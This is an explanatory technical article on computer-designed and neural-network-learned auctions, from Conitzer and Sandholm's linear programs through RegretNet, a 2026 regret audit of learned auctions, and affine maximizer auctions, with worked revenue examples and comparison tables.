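# Automated and Learned Mechanism Design: From Conitzer and Sandholm to RegretNet

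## What is a mechanism, and how did Conitzer and Sandholm get a computer to design one?

Mechanism design is the part of economics and game theory that studies how to write rules for a group decision when people hold private information and may lie about it. A mechanism is a rule that maps the preferences people report to an outcome and, where the rules allow money, to payments. Auctions, voting procedures and divorce settlements are all mechanisms. Economists traditionally found mechanisms by hand, each with a proof that covered a whole class of situations. In 2002 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed having a computer search for the best mechanism for one particular case, an approach they called automated mechanism design.

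### Types and honest reports

A participant's type is its private preferences, such as a bidder's values for the items in an auction. The designer knows only a probability distribution over types, called the prior.

A mechanism is truthful if honest reporting is each participant's best choice whatever the others report. Such a mechanism is also called dominant-strategy incentive compatible (DSIC) or strategyproof. Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) is weaker, requiring only that honesty be best on average when the others are honest and their types follow the prior. A bidder in a BIC mechanism may therefore gain by lying after learning a rival's bid, or if their idea of the prior differs from the designer's.

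The designer usually also wants people to take part. A mechanism is individually rational if an honest participant never ends up worse off than if they had stayed out. A looser version, "ex interim" individual rationality, requires this only on average over the other participants' types.

By the revelation principle, a designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which nobody gains by lying. Conitzer and Sandholm explain why in *Automated Mechanism Design for a Self-Interested Designer*, using an imaginary interface layer placed in front of any mechanism in which people misreport their types strategically. People tell the layer their types, and it submits whatever lie each of them would have told. Because the layer already submits those lies, nobody gains by lying to it, and the outcome is the same as before. Considering only these mechanisms helps with computation because "nobody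 gains by lying" is a list of inequalities, which a computer can handle.

### The VCG mechanism

The best-known general mechanism is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG. It picks the outcome o* with the highest total reported value, and charges each participant the loss that it causes the others:

payment of i = (the highest total value the others could get if i were absent) − (the total value the others get at o*)

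If two bidders bid 0.8 and 0.3 for one item, the first bidder wins. The second would have had the item, worth 0.3 to him, if she had not taken part, but now he gets nothing, so she pays 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. He pays nothing because she would get the same value without him.

With one item, VCG is the auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose one bidder values the item at 0.8 and the other at 0.3. If both bid truthfully, the first wins and pays 0.3. She cannot lower her price by bidding less. If she bids 0.5, she still pays 0.3, and if she bids 0.2, she loses an item that would have left her 0.5 ahead. The second bidder could win by bidding 0.9, but he would then pay 0.8 for something worth 0.3 to him. In general, after paying, a participant is left with the total value of the outcome minus an amount that its own report cannot change, so it does best when VCG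 finds the outcome with the highest true total value.

VCG needs no prior, which is a large part of its appeal. But it maximises total value, while a seller usually cares about revenue. It also needs payments, so it can't be used in a barter exchange or an election.

### Two bidders, two items

The running example from here on is an auction in which two bidders compete for two items. Each bidder's value for each item is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values to a bidder.

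Because values add up, VCG sells each item separately, at the lower of the two bids. The chance that both bids exceed x is (1 − x)², and integrating that from 0 to 1 gives an expected lower bid of 1/3. The expected revenue from the two items is therefore 2/3.

In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction that maximises the seller's expected revenue from a single item when bidders' values are independent. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) summarises his result. With the right payments, an allocation rule is truthful exactly when it is monotone, meaning that a higher bid never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. Myerson then replaced each value v with a "virtual value", v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F is the distribution of values and f its density. The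 subtracted term accounts for the discount the seller must give bidders with higher values in order to sell at v. The optimal auction gives the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value, if that is positive. For values uniform on 0 to 1, the virtual value is 2v − 1, which is positive when v is above 1/2, so Myerson's auction is the VCG auction with a reserve price of 1/2.

Its revenue per item takes three cases to compute:

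- With probability 1/4 both values are below 1/2 and the item stays unsold.
- With probability 1/2 exactly one is above, and that bidder pays 1/2. This contributes 1/4.
- With probability 1/4 both are above, and the winner pays the lower value, on average 2/3. This contributes 1/6.

The sum is 5/12, so two separate Myerson auctions earn 5/6, or about 0.833, which is a quarter more than VCG.

The best possible revenue is higher than 0.833, but nobody knows exactly what it is. A seller of two items can offer a discount on the pair or sell lotteries, which give the buyer an item with some probability, and so distinguish among buyers more finely than two separate auctions can. In *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026) put the revenue of the best known truthful auction for this example at about 0.876 and proved that no truthful auction can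 earn more than 0.892.

Work from the last months of 2026 has not solved the general problem of designing optimal multi-item auctions. In October, Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, gave an explicit optimal auction for any number of bidders and items, but only when each value can take just two levels. With many levels, they showed that computing the optimal revenue is #P-hard even for two items, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in #P, a class of problems about counting solutions. In November, Mikami (2026), in *Optimality of Separate Selling with Finite-Support Values*, still described the problem as solved analytically in only a limited number of cases. He also showed that, with two or more bidders and a finite list of possible values, auctioning each item separately is optimal only if a seller facing a single buyer would do best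 to offer every item at its highest possible value. A fine, even grid of values between 0 and 1 fails this condition, because a seller earns far more from a lone buyer at a price near 1/2 than at a price of 1.

### Design as an optimisation problem

So theory gives a seller of two items very little to go on. Conitzer and Sandholm's answer was to stop looking for a formula. *Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's thesis, sets out their formulation. The input is a finite set of outcomes, a finite list of types for each participant, the prior, each participant's utility u for each outcome given its type, and an objective such as total utility or revenue. A type profile θ is one type for each participant. The mechanism is then a table with a row for every profile, and the unknowns are the entries:

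- p(o | θ), the probability of choosing outcome o when the participants report θ;
- πᵢ(θ), the payment of participant i at θ.

Truthfulness becomes one inequality for every participant, profile and possible lie:

Σₒ p(o | θ) uᵢ(θᵢ, o) − πᵢ(θ) ≥ Σₒ p(o | θ′) uᵢ(θᵢ, o) − πᵢ(θ′)

Here θ′ is the profile θ with i's report changed to some other type on the list. The left side is what i gets by reporting honestly, and the right side is what i gets by lying. For BIC, the designer averages both sides over the others' types, which leaves far fewer inequalities. Individual rationality requires the left side to be at least zero. If the objective is revenue, it is the sum of all payments, weighted by the probability of each profile.

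These expressions are all linear in the unknowns, because the utilities and the prior are given numbers. The design problem is therefore a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently, and for a fixed number of participants its size grows only polynomially with the number of types and outcomes. Intuitively, randomisation helps because if two mechanisms are truthful, a mechanism that tosses a coin after the reports are in to choose between them is truthful too. The truthful randomised mechanisms therefore form a convex region with no holes, and a solver can move through it towards the optimum.

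In a deterministic mechanism, every p(o | θ) must be 0 or 1, so the program becomes a mixed-integer program (MIP), in which some variables must be whole numbers. Finding the best such mechanism without payments is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if only one participant reports a type, the prior is uniform and the objective is total utility, as long as there is a second participant whose preferences everyone knows.

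The proof encodes a logic puzzle in which the task is to assign true or false to variables so that as few clauses as possible, such as "x or not y", are satisfied. This puzzle is itself NP-complete. For each variable x, the reporting participant has a possible type that is equally happy with the outcomes "x true" and "x false", and the designer has to pick one of them. For each clause, there is a type that gets a little utility from any outcome that would satisfy the clause. The second participant likes a different outcome, which is worthless to the first, and the designer would gain by choosing it for every clause type. But a participant with a clause type would then report a variable type instead if the outcome picked for that variable satisfies the clause. The designer can therefore gain only on clauses that the assignment leaves unsatisfied, so finding the best mechanism also solves the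 puzzle.

Payments make the problem easy if the designer wants to maximize total value and does not care how much people pay, because VCG already solves it. But Conitzer and Sandholm proved that finding the deterministic mechanism that maximizes a seller's revenue is still NP-complete, even with a single buyer.

### A divorce settlement

Conitzer and Sandholm give a small example in which an arbitrator decides what happens to a couple's painting. The arbitrator can give it to the husband, give it to the wife, hang it in a museum under joint ownership, or burn it. Each spouse is of low type with probability 0.8 and of high type with probability 0.2. A low type gets utility 2 from owning the painting and 1 from joint ownership, while a high type gets 100 and 50. Either type gets 0 if the other spouse has it and −10 if it burns.

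With no payments and no randomness, the best truthful mechanism always gives the husband the painting, regardless of what anyone reports. Its expected total utility is only 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100 = 21.6.

If the arbitrator settles for BIC, the solver produces a different mechanism. Two low types share the painting, a lone high type gets it, and if both claim to be high, the arbitrator burns it. Consider a wife of low type. Honesty gives her 1 if her husband is low and 0 if he is high, so 0.8 on average. If she claims to be high, she gets the painting with probability 0.8 and sees it burned with probability 0.2, for an average of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4, so she is better off being honest. With joint ownership in place of burning, the lie would be worth 1.8 and she would tell it. The burning serves only as a threat, and it is rarely carried out, since two high types meet only 4% of the time.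 But she would lie if she knew that her husband was low, so the mechanism is BIC but not truthful.

Conitzer's lecture slides, *Automated mechanism design*, work through the same game on a different scale and add VCG for comparison. The table converts all values to the units used here. The total in the last row follows from the mechanism's rules. Totals are net of payments.

| Mechanism | Both low | One high | Both high | Expected total utility |
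|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful, no payments, deterministic | husband | husband | husband | 21.6 |
| VCG (truthful, with payments) | shared, each pays 1 | high type, pays 2 | shared, each pays 50 | 31.36 |
| BIC, no payments, deterministic | shared | high type | burn | 32.48 |
| BIC, no payments, randomised | husband 57%, wife 43% | high type | husband 55%, burn 45% | 35.1 |
| Truthful, with payments, deterministic | husband | high type; the wife pays 2 if it is her | wife, pays 2 | 36.88 |

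VCG is best compared with the solver's mechanism in the last row, because both are truthful and use payments. Both always put the painting where it has the most value, but VCG takes 100 from the couple when both are high. The solver's mechanism offers the wife the painting for 2 and otherwise leaves it with the husband, which takes far less money from the couple. A person could have designed this mechanism without a computer, but VCG doesn't produce it because its objective ignores payments.

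An arbitrator who wants to maximise his own income gets a harsher mechanism. It is truthful and individually rational, but when both spouses are of low type, the arbitrator burns the painting and pays each of them 10 in compensation. Selling it to the husband for 2 in that case would let a husband of high type claim to be low and pay 2 as well, when the arbitrator could otherwise charge him 100. Expected income is 23.2 with the burning and 21.6 without it. Myerson's reserve price is a milder way to make low bids less attractive, since it leaves the item unsold.

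### The first experiments

*Applications of Automated Mechanism Design*, Conitzer and Sandholm's first experimental paper, reported results from running the method with CPLEX, a commercial solver. They began with a problem whose answer they knew: selling one item to two bidders, with values uniform over 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The solver returned a rule that keeps the item if both bids are below 0.5 and otherwise gives it to the highest bidder. This is Myerson's auction for this case, but the solver did not produce the general theorem. *Automated Mechanism Design* acknowledges that the solver did not formulate the problem either.

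They then tried two items and two bidders, a case where no theory could supply the answer. Each bidder strongly wants neither item, only the first, only the second, or both, with equal probability. A strongly wanted item is worth 2 and any other item 1, except that a bidder who strongly wants both values the pair at 6. The computed auction earns 3.9375 in expectation, against 2.6875 for VCG. The extra revenue comes partly from withholding items. If one bidder strongly wants neither item, the other gets only the items he strongly wants, and any others go unsold. The gain is nearly half, but the comparison somewhat favors the computed auction, which is only BIC and individually rational only on average, while VCG is truthful and never leaves an honest bidder worse off. Some of the gap may be due to VCG's stronger guarantees.

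Conitzer and Sandholm also used the solver to show that a seller of several items can sometimes earn more by using lotteries. In their example, a single buyer wants only item A (value 1, probability 0.3), wants only item B (value 1, probability 0.3), or is happy with either one (value 0.75, probability 0.4). The best deterministic mechanism earns 0.825 in expectation. The best randomised one earns 0.9, which is the buyer's entire expected value. It sells the flexible buyer a ticket for 0.75 that yields A with probability 0.75 and B otherwise. A buyer who wants only A gains nothing by taking the ticket, because a 0.75 chance of getting A is worth exactly the ticket's price.

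In another test, two people had to decide whether to pay for a bridge that costs 6. One valued it at 1 or 10 and the other at 2 or 11. Impossibility theorems show that no mechanism can, across all problems of this kind, build exactly when it is worthwhile, collect exactly the cost, and keep everyone willing to take part. But for these particular values, the solver found a BIC mechanism that meets all three conditions. When Conitzer and Sandholm required full truthfulness, the best mechanism built the bridge only two-thirds of the time in one of the cases where it was worth building.

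### What the table cannot hold

The time needed to find the best deterministic truthful mechanism rose steeply with the number of participants. On random problems with four outcomes, four types per participant and no payments, it took 0.02 seconds for two participants, 8.32 seconds for four and 709.85 seconds for five. Finding the best randomised BIC mechanism for five took only 0.52 seconds. With four participants and revenue as the objective, the search for a deterministic truthful mechanism had produced no answer after six hours.

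Computers have improved since then, but the table grows exponentially with the number of bidders. If each bidder has T possible types, n bidders have Tⁿ profiles and up to nTⁿ⁺¹ truthfulness constraints. T also grows exponentially with the number of items. In the running example, ten possible values per item give each bidder 100 types, so there are 10,000 profiles and about 2 million constraints. A third bidder raises this to a million profiles and about 300 million constraints. In 2026, Jiang and colleagues solved the exact linear program for two bidders with up to ten values per item, but found it intractable with twelve or more.

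Ten values also only roughly approximate a continuous range, so the table is an exact solution for a slightly different auction. The optimal revenue on that grid is 1.021, well above the upper limit of 0.892 for any truthful auction in the continuous example, because the grid rounds every value up.

This affects honesty as well as revenue, because the inequalities cover only the types on the list. Suppose the list is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and the rule sells an item at 0.5 to a buyer who reports 0.5 or more. The rule is truthful for the listed types. But a buyer whose value is 0.45 would pay 0.5 and lose 0.05 if she reported the nearest listed value, so she does better to report 0.25 and not buy. *Automated Mechanism Design* acknowledges in a footnote that types are often continuous and leaves better methods for them to future research. Neural networks became one such method, since they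 take any bid as input and need no table.

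## How does RegretNet learn an auction, and how truthful is the result?

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2020) introduced RegretNet, a neural network for auctions with several bidders and several items. It takes bids as input and outputs an allocation and payments. A neural network is a long formula with thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps that improve a score. This works only if the score is differentiable, meaning that it varies smoothly with the weights, so economists and computer scientists who design mechanisms this way call their field "differentiable economics". The seller needs a large sample of type profiles drawn from the prior instead of a table.

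### From bids to an outcome

RegretNet has two parts, an allocation network and a payment network, and both take all the bids as input. In the running example, the input is four numbers, two from each bidder.

For each item, the allocation network computes a score for every bidder and one more for leaving the item unsold. The softmax function then turns the scores s into probabilities z. Bidder i gets item j with probability

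zᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the bidders and the unsold option. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. They always add up to 1, so the auction can't sell the same item twice. In general the result is a lottery, but if one score is far above the others, the item goes to that bidder almost for certain.

The payment network outputs a fraction αᵢ between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of what it receives:

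πᵢ = αᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ

Suppose a bidder bids 0.8 and 0.4 on two items and gets each with probability one half. Based on the bids, the expected value is 0.6, and if the payment fraction is 0.7, the bidder pays 0.42. If the bids were honest, the bidder keeps the other 30% of the value, so the auction is individually rational whatever the network's weights are. The seller can also wait until the lottery is drawn and charge 70% of the bids on the items won. The average payment is the same, and a bidder who wins nothing pays nothing.

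Truthfulness is harder to build in, because nobody has a workable description of all truthful auctions with several bidders and several items. (Such a description exists for a single bidder, and RochetNet, from the same paper, uses it.) So Dütting and colleagues let the network produce auctions that are not fully truthful, measure how far they fall short, and penalise the shortfall.

### Regret

Their measure is regret, the most a bidder could gain by misreporting while the other bids stay fixed. For a bidder i with true values vᵢ, facing bids v₋ᵢ from the others, it is

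regretᵢ(v) = max over v′ᵢ of uᵢ(vᵢ; v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ; vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)

The first term is the bidder's utility from the best possible report, and the second is the utility from an honest one.

In a first-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins and pays her own bid. Suppose a bidder values the item at 0.8 and her rival bids 0.5. If she bids honestly, she wins, pays 0.8 and earns 0. If she bids just above 0.5, she still wins and earns almost 0.3, so her regret is 0.3. In the VCG auction she would pay 0.5 with any winning bid, so her regret would be zero.

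Regret varies by profile. If the rival had bid 0.9, no lie would have helped her even in the first-price auction. RegretNet's training uses the average regret over the prior. For a first-price auction with two bidders and uniform values, that average is 1/6, or about 0.167, which is much larger than the figures below.

If average regret is zero for every bidder, the auction is truthful, except perhaps at profiles that have probability zero. If the average is 0.001, Dütting and colleagues can guarantee only that the probability of regret exceeding 0.01 is at most 10%.

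### Training

The seller wants the highest revenue at zero regret. The augmented Lagrangian method turns this into a single score, the loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −revenue + Σᵢ λᵢRᵢ + (ρ/2)(Σᵢ Rᵢ)²

Revenue and Rᵢ, the regret of bidder i, are averages over sampled profiles. The multiplier λᵢ weights bidder i's regret, and ρ weights an extra penalty on the square of the total regret.

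Rᵢ contains a maximum over all possible lies, which has no formula, so every round of training includes a search for the best lie:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles from a sample of 640,000.
2. For each bidder in each profile, start with some lie and improve it by gradient ascent, meaning 25 small steps in the direction that raises the bidder's utility fastest.
3. Treat the gain from the resulting lie as the bidder's regret, and move all the weights one step in the direction that lowers the loss.
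4. After every 100 batches, raise each λᵢ by ρ times the regret of bidder i.

So the weight on regret keeps rising as long as a bidder can gain by lying. Training makes up to 80 passes over the sample, and each time a batch comes up again, the search for lies resumes from those it found before. In Dütting and colleagues' runs, training mostly raised revenue at first and reduced regret later. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) points out that the balance between revenue and regret in the finished auction depends partly on the designer's choice of starting values for λ and ρ and of how fast ρ grows.

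### Revenue

For the running example, RegretNet earns 0.878 with regret below 0.001. The larger test has three bidders and ten items, with values again uniform between 0 and 1. Its figures come from the paper's 2019 conference version, *Optimal auctions through deep learning*. The VCG figure follows because the second-highest of three uniform values averages 1/2.

| | Two bidders, two items | Three bidders, ten items |
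|---|---|---|
| VCG revenue | 0.667 | 5.000 |
| Revenue from a separate Myerson auction for each item | 0.833 | 5.310 |
| RegretNet revenue | 0.878 | 5.541 |
| RegretNet regret | below 0.001 | below 0.002 |

The gain over separate Myerson auctions is about 5% in the small auction and 4% in the large one. It falls below 1% with five bidders and ten items, as expected, because separate auctions become optimal as the number of bidders grows.

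RegretNet's revenue of 0.878 is slightly above the 0.876 of the best known truthful auction, but this doesn't show that it can outperform every truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues tested on 10,000 profiles, and chance alone could move the average by about 0.004. Regret can also raise revenue. With one bidder and two items, where the optimal revenue is known to be 0.550, RegretNet earned 0.554, and Dütting and colleagues attributed the excess to its small remaining regret. In the running example, the best truthful auctions found by earlier computer searches earned 0.862, and Dütting and colleagues thought it very unlikely that regret could explain RegretNet's lead over them. They seem to have been right, since Jiang and colleagues' figure of 0.876 shows that a truthful auction can achieve nearly all of that gain.

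RegretNet also handles auctions that are far too large for Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program. With two bidders, three items and only five possible values per item, the linear program took 69 hours. RegretNet took about nine hours on the continuous version, and under 13 hours with ten items. The linear program produced more revenue, 1.53 against 1.291, but only because its grid of values was coarse. When Dütting and colleagues rounded continuous bids to the nearest listed value, the linear program's mechanism had regret of 0.019, and some honest bidders paid more than their items were worth to them.

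### What the generalisation bound assumes

A network could in principle have low regret on the profiles it trained on and high regret elsewhere. Dütting and colleagues prove a bound on this. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of L profiles, every auction that the network can represent satisfies

expected regret ≤ regret on the sample + 2Δ + C√(log(1/δ)/L)

with both regrets averaged over the bidders. C is a constant, and Δ grows with the number of weights and shrinks to zero as the sample grows. A similar inequality covers revenue.

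In practice the bound is very loose. For the running example, with roughly 22,000 weights and 640,000 profiles, Δ is about 1, ignoring a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem scales values so that no bundle is worth more than 1, so a bound of that size rules out almost nothing.

The theorem also assumes that the best lie is known exactly. Its "regret on the sample" uses the true maximum gain over all lies at each sampled profile, whereas training and testing use whatever lie gradient ascent finds. The theorem limits the error from sampling too few profiles, but not the error from failing to find the best lie. If the search finds a gain of 0.001 where the best lie would gain 0.1, the bound applies to the 0.1.

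An appendix gives a version for a simpler search, which tries a fixed number of random lies at each profile. This version assumes that allocations and payments change at a limited rate as a bid changes. Its extra error term shrinks very slowly when there are many items. With ten items, halving that term takes about a thousand times as many lies. In the experiments, a hundred random lies per profile were enough to train a good auction for the running example, but in the largest auctions they left more regret than gradient ascent did.

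No theorem in the paper covers the gradient ascent used to search for profitable lies. The best lie it finds gives only a lower bound on regret, because the search may miss a more profitable one. *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (2022) therefore objects that RegretNet's regret "can only be measured empirically", although a mixed-integer program can compute it exactly for small networks.

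The first-price auction shows how a search can fail. The bidder still values the item at 0.8 and her rival still bids 0.5. If gradient ascent starts from a bid of 0.7, it moves down towards 0.5 and finds nearly all of the 0.3 she could gain. If it starts from 0.3, it stays there, because she loses at that bid and at any bid close to it, and the search returns a regret of zero. With a single random start, this happens half the time. A trained network's allocation rule is smoother than this, but it can still be nearly flat over wide ranges of bids, so Dütting and colleagues ran their final tests with 1,000 random starts for each bidder and profile, and 2,000 steps from each start.

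### The 2026 audit

Later networks were not always tested as thoroughly. ALGnet recasts training as a game between an auctioneer and a misreporter that looks for profitable lies. Its test used 300 starts and 300 very small steps. RegretFormer, from *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*, uses attention, a central component of large language models, and has the designer set a regret budget. The standard test of RegretFormer used one start.

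*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, January 2026) retested all three with a better search. The search first takes one item at a time, holds the bidder's other bids at their true values, and tries 1,000 evenly spaced bids for that item. With ten items this takes 10,000 trials per bidder, while trying every combination would take 10³⁰. The largest gain from lying about one item is already a lower bound on regret. For three bidders and ten items, ALGnet's reported regret of 0.00156 was below this lower bound of 0.00217, so the original test must have missed more profitable lies.

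Gradient ascent then starts from these single-item lies and from one bid that combines them all. For RegretFormer, whose utility surface has many more false peaks, You and colleagues added 240 randomised starts. They checked the method on ALGnet. For the running example, it found a regret of 0.00071, compared with 0.00072 from an exhaustive search. For five bidders and ten items, it matched the result of a 217-hour gradient search in 1.2 hours.

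The table shows what they found. The ratios follow from their figures, and the two RegretFormers for the small auction have different regret budgets.

| Network | Reported regret | Regret in the audit | Ratio | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two bidders, two items* | | | | |
| RegretNet | 0.00026 | 0.00026 | 1 | 0.878 |
| ALGnet | 0.00071 | 0.00072 | 1 | 0.880 |
| RegretFormer, tight budget | 0.00004 | 0.01831 | over 400 | 0.862 |
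| RegretFormer, loose budget | 0.00059 | 0.02165 | 37 | 0.902 |
| *Three bidders, ten items* | | | | |
| RegretNet | 0.00162 | 0.00162 | 1 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.00156 | 0.00473 | 3 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.00517 | 0.36580 | 71 | 6.18 |

RegretNet does well, though not perfectly. With five bidders and ten items, its regret rose from 0.0047 to 0.0053. RegretFormer's result for ten items is far worse than You and colleagues' phrase "over 40 times" suggests. The ten items are together worth 7.5 on average to the bidders who value them most, so revenue of 6.18 leaves honest bidders at most 1.32 between them, or 0.44 each. A bidder who lies well gains another 0.37 on average, so it would be odd to call the auction approximately truthful.

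The small auction also shows a warning sign, because the RegretFormer with the loose budget earns 0.902, above Jiang and colleagues' upper limit of 0.892 for truthful auctions.

More computation does not always find more regret. The ten-item RegretFormer had a measured regret of only 0.011 when You and colleagues tested it with RegretNet's 1,000 starts and 2,000 steps, but 0.144 with ALGnet's settings, which use fewer starts and fewer, much smaller steps. On RegretNet, however, ALGnet's settings found only a quarter of the regret that RegretNet's own test did. Regret figures are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same search. The ten-item figures also reflect only the best lies found so far, and a better search could raise them.

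A weak search makes an auction look more truthful than it is, because reported regret is the gain from the best lie found. It also makes revenue look higher, because reported revenue is what the auction would earn if everyone bid honestly. For example, with two bidders and values uniform on [0, 1], a first-price auction would earn an average of 2/3 per item from honest bids, twice as much as VCG. But bidders gain by bidding below their values. In equilibrium, each bids half their value, and revenue falls to 1/3, the same as VCG. If the search missed the gain from bidding lower, the first-price auction would appear to have zero regret and twice its equilibrium revenue.

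The problem gets worse if the same weak search also guides training. The loss penalizes only the lies that the search finds, so training pushes the network to raise payments wherever the search fails. This probably explains much of RegretFormer's extra revenue, and a seller is unlikely to collect 6.18 from bidders who have worked out how to lie.

### Beyond auctions

The same approach works for other rules that must account for how people respond. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) trains a network to set the payoffs of a game, using a second, pretrained network to predict how the players will behave. Its applications include contracts for teams and machine scheduling. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) extends the idea to voting and AI alignment. Developers often train language models on people's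 judgements about which of two answers is better. Those people disagree, so fitting a single reward model to all their judgements aggregates their preferences. According to An and Du, this often amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every alternative a voter ranks below it, even when the developers didn't mean to choose a voting rule. Their review lists 18 open problems, including how to make learned rules robust to strategic manipulation and how to certify them. It also cites You and colleagues' audit as evidence that a learned mechanism can seem truthful in training but fail against a stronger search for lies.

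## What do learned affine maximizers gain and lose by being truthful by construction?

An affine maximizer auction (AMA) is VCG with a weight on each bidder and a boost added to each allocation. An AMA is truthful whatever its weights and boosts, so a computer can adjust them to raise revenue without searching for profitable lies. But some truthful auctions are not AMAs, and the highest-revenue one may be among them.

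### Weights, boosts and prices

The seller fixes a list of allocations, a positive weight wᵢ for each bidder and a boost λ(a) for each allocation a. Once the bids are in, each allocation has a score,

S(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ bᵢ(a) + λ(a)

where bᵢ(a) is the value that bidder i reports for what it gets in a. The auction picks the allocation a* with the highest score. If S₋ᵢ(a) is the score without bidder i's term, bidder i pays

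πᵢ = (1/wᵢ) [ maxₐ S₋ᵢ(a) − S₋ᵢ(a*) ]

With every weight at 1, every boost at 0 and every possible allocation on the list, this is VCG.

With the earlier bids of 0.8 and 0.3 for one item, a boost of 0.5 on "no sale" makes the three scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.5, so the first bidder still wins. Without her, the best score would be 0.5, so she pays 0.5 instead of the 0.3 that VCG charged. If she had bid 0.4, the item would have stayed unsold. The boost acts as a reserve price, and for values uniform on 0 to 1 this AMA is Myerson's optimal auction.

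Weights handicap one bidder against another. If the first bidder has a weight of 1, the second has a weight of 2, and there is no boost, the second bidder's bid of 0.3 counts as 0.6, so the first bidder pays 0.6 if he wins.

With two items, a boost can also raise what bidders pay when they split the items. Suppose one bidder bids 0.8 for the first item and 0.2 for the second, and the other bids 0.3 and 0.6. VCG gives each bidder the item they value more and collects 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If both allocations that give one bidder everything get a boost of 0.2, the split still has the highest score, 1.4 against 1.2 and 1.1. The first bidder now pays 1.1 − 0.6 = 0.5 and the second pays 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so revenue rises to 0.9.

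The argument that VCG is truthful carries over to every AMA. A bidder with true values vᵢ is left with

vᵢ(a*) − πᵢ = (1/wᵢ) [ wᵢ vᵢ(a*) + S₋ᵢ(a*) ] − (1/wᵢ) maxₐ S₋ᵢ(a)

The last term contains only the other bidders' bids, so bidder i cannot change it. The first bracket is the score of a* at bidder i's true values. If the bidder is honest, the auction picks the allocation that maximizes this bracket, so no lie can do better. The auction is also individually rational. When the bidder is honest, the winning score is at least the score of the allocation that would win without the bidder, so the difference is never negative as long as nobody dislikes receiving items.

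*DiffAuction* (Su, Si and Wang, 2026) puts the same argument in terms of prices. For each bidder, the other bids set a price on every allocation, and the allocation with the highest score is the one that every bidder likes best at their own prices.

The proof holds only if the seller fixes the weights, boosts and list of allocations without looking at the bids. A seller who raised the "no sale" boost after seeing a high bid would give bidders a reason to bid low.

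### Learning the parameters

Anton Likhodedov and Tuomas Sandholm began tuning AMAs by computer in 2004. They drew sample profiles from the prior and used gradient methods to search for weights and boosts that raised average revenue on those samples. Their list contained every deterministic allocation. With n bidders and m items there are (n + 1)ᵐ allocations, or 9 in the running example but more than a million with three bidders and ten items.

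Michael Curry, Sandholm and John Dickerson made the allocations themselves learnable in *Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions*. Their lottery AMA starts from a list of 2,048 or 4,096 random lotteries, and training adjusts the probabilities in each lottery along with its boost. The loss is the negative of the revenue.

Gradient methods need a smooth function, but picking the allocation with the highest score can make the outcome change abruptly. Curry and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a softmax during training, which blends the allocations. The finished auction uses the true maximum, which the proof of truthfulness requires. Poor training can therefore reduce the seller's revenue but cannot make lying profitable, whereas in RegretNet it can do both.

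On the running example, the lottery AMA earned 0.868 and RegretNet earned 0.878. The AMA could sell lotteries but ended up using seven to ten allocations, all deterministic. Lotteries mattered far more on a distribution that Curry and colleagues designed to favor lotteries, with four items and two bidders who each want only one item. Over eight training runs, lottery AMAs earned 2.06 on average and deterministic ones earned 0.84, and the worst lottery run beat the best deterministic run.

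AMAs can earn more than 0.868 in the running example. Pingzhong Tang and Sandholm had already computed the best parameters for a small family of AMAs that combine reserve prices with a boost for bundles, and these earn 0.871. Curry and colleagues then reached 0.872 by taking the few allocations that a trained auction used, resetting them to their random starting values and training only those. An equally short list with fresh random starts averaged 0.772. A long list seems to help mainly because it contains more starting points, some of them lucky. Since no truthful auction can earn more than 0.892, restricting the search to AMAs costs the seller at most about 2% here.

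Larger auctions were harder. With three bidders and ten items, the lottery AMA earned 5.345, barely above the 5.31 from separate Myerson auctions. With five bidders and ten items, several attempts failed to match separate Myerson auctions. For uniform values, separate Myerson auctions together form an AMA, with equal weights and a boost of 0.5 for every unsold item, so the AMA class itself does not prevent a match. But with five bidders and ten items, that AMA needs all 6¹⁰ deterministic allocations, about 60 million, and a list of 4,096 leaves out nearly all of them.

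### A transformer that builds the list

*A Scalable Neural Network for DSIC Affine Maximizer Auction Design* (Duan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduced AMenuNet, which earned more revenue from short lists. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to produce the allocations, boosts and weights from public descriptions of the bidders and items, rather than adjusting each allocation and boost directly. One part of the network relates the items to each other for each bidder, and another relates the bidders to each other for each item. The auction uses the bids only after the list is complete, so the result is an ordinary AMA and exactly truthful.

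The table gives average revenue in Duan and colleagues' tests, with values uniform on 0 to 1.

| | 2 bidders, 5 items | 3 bidders, 10 items | 5 bidders, 5 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.665 | 5.000 | 3.332 |
| Separate Myerson auctions | 2.076 | 5.314 | 3.357 |
| Lottery AMA | 2.235 | 5.345 | 2.853 |
| AMenuNet | 2.277 | 5.590 | 3.392 |
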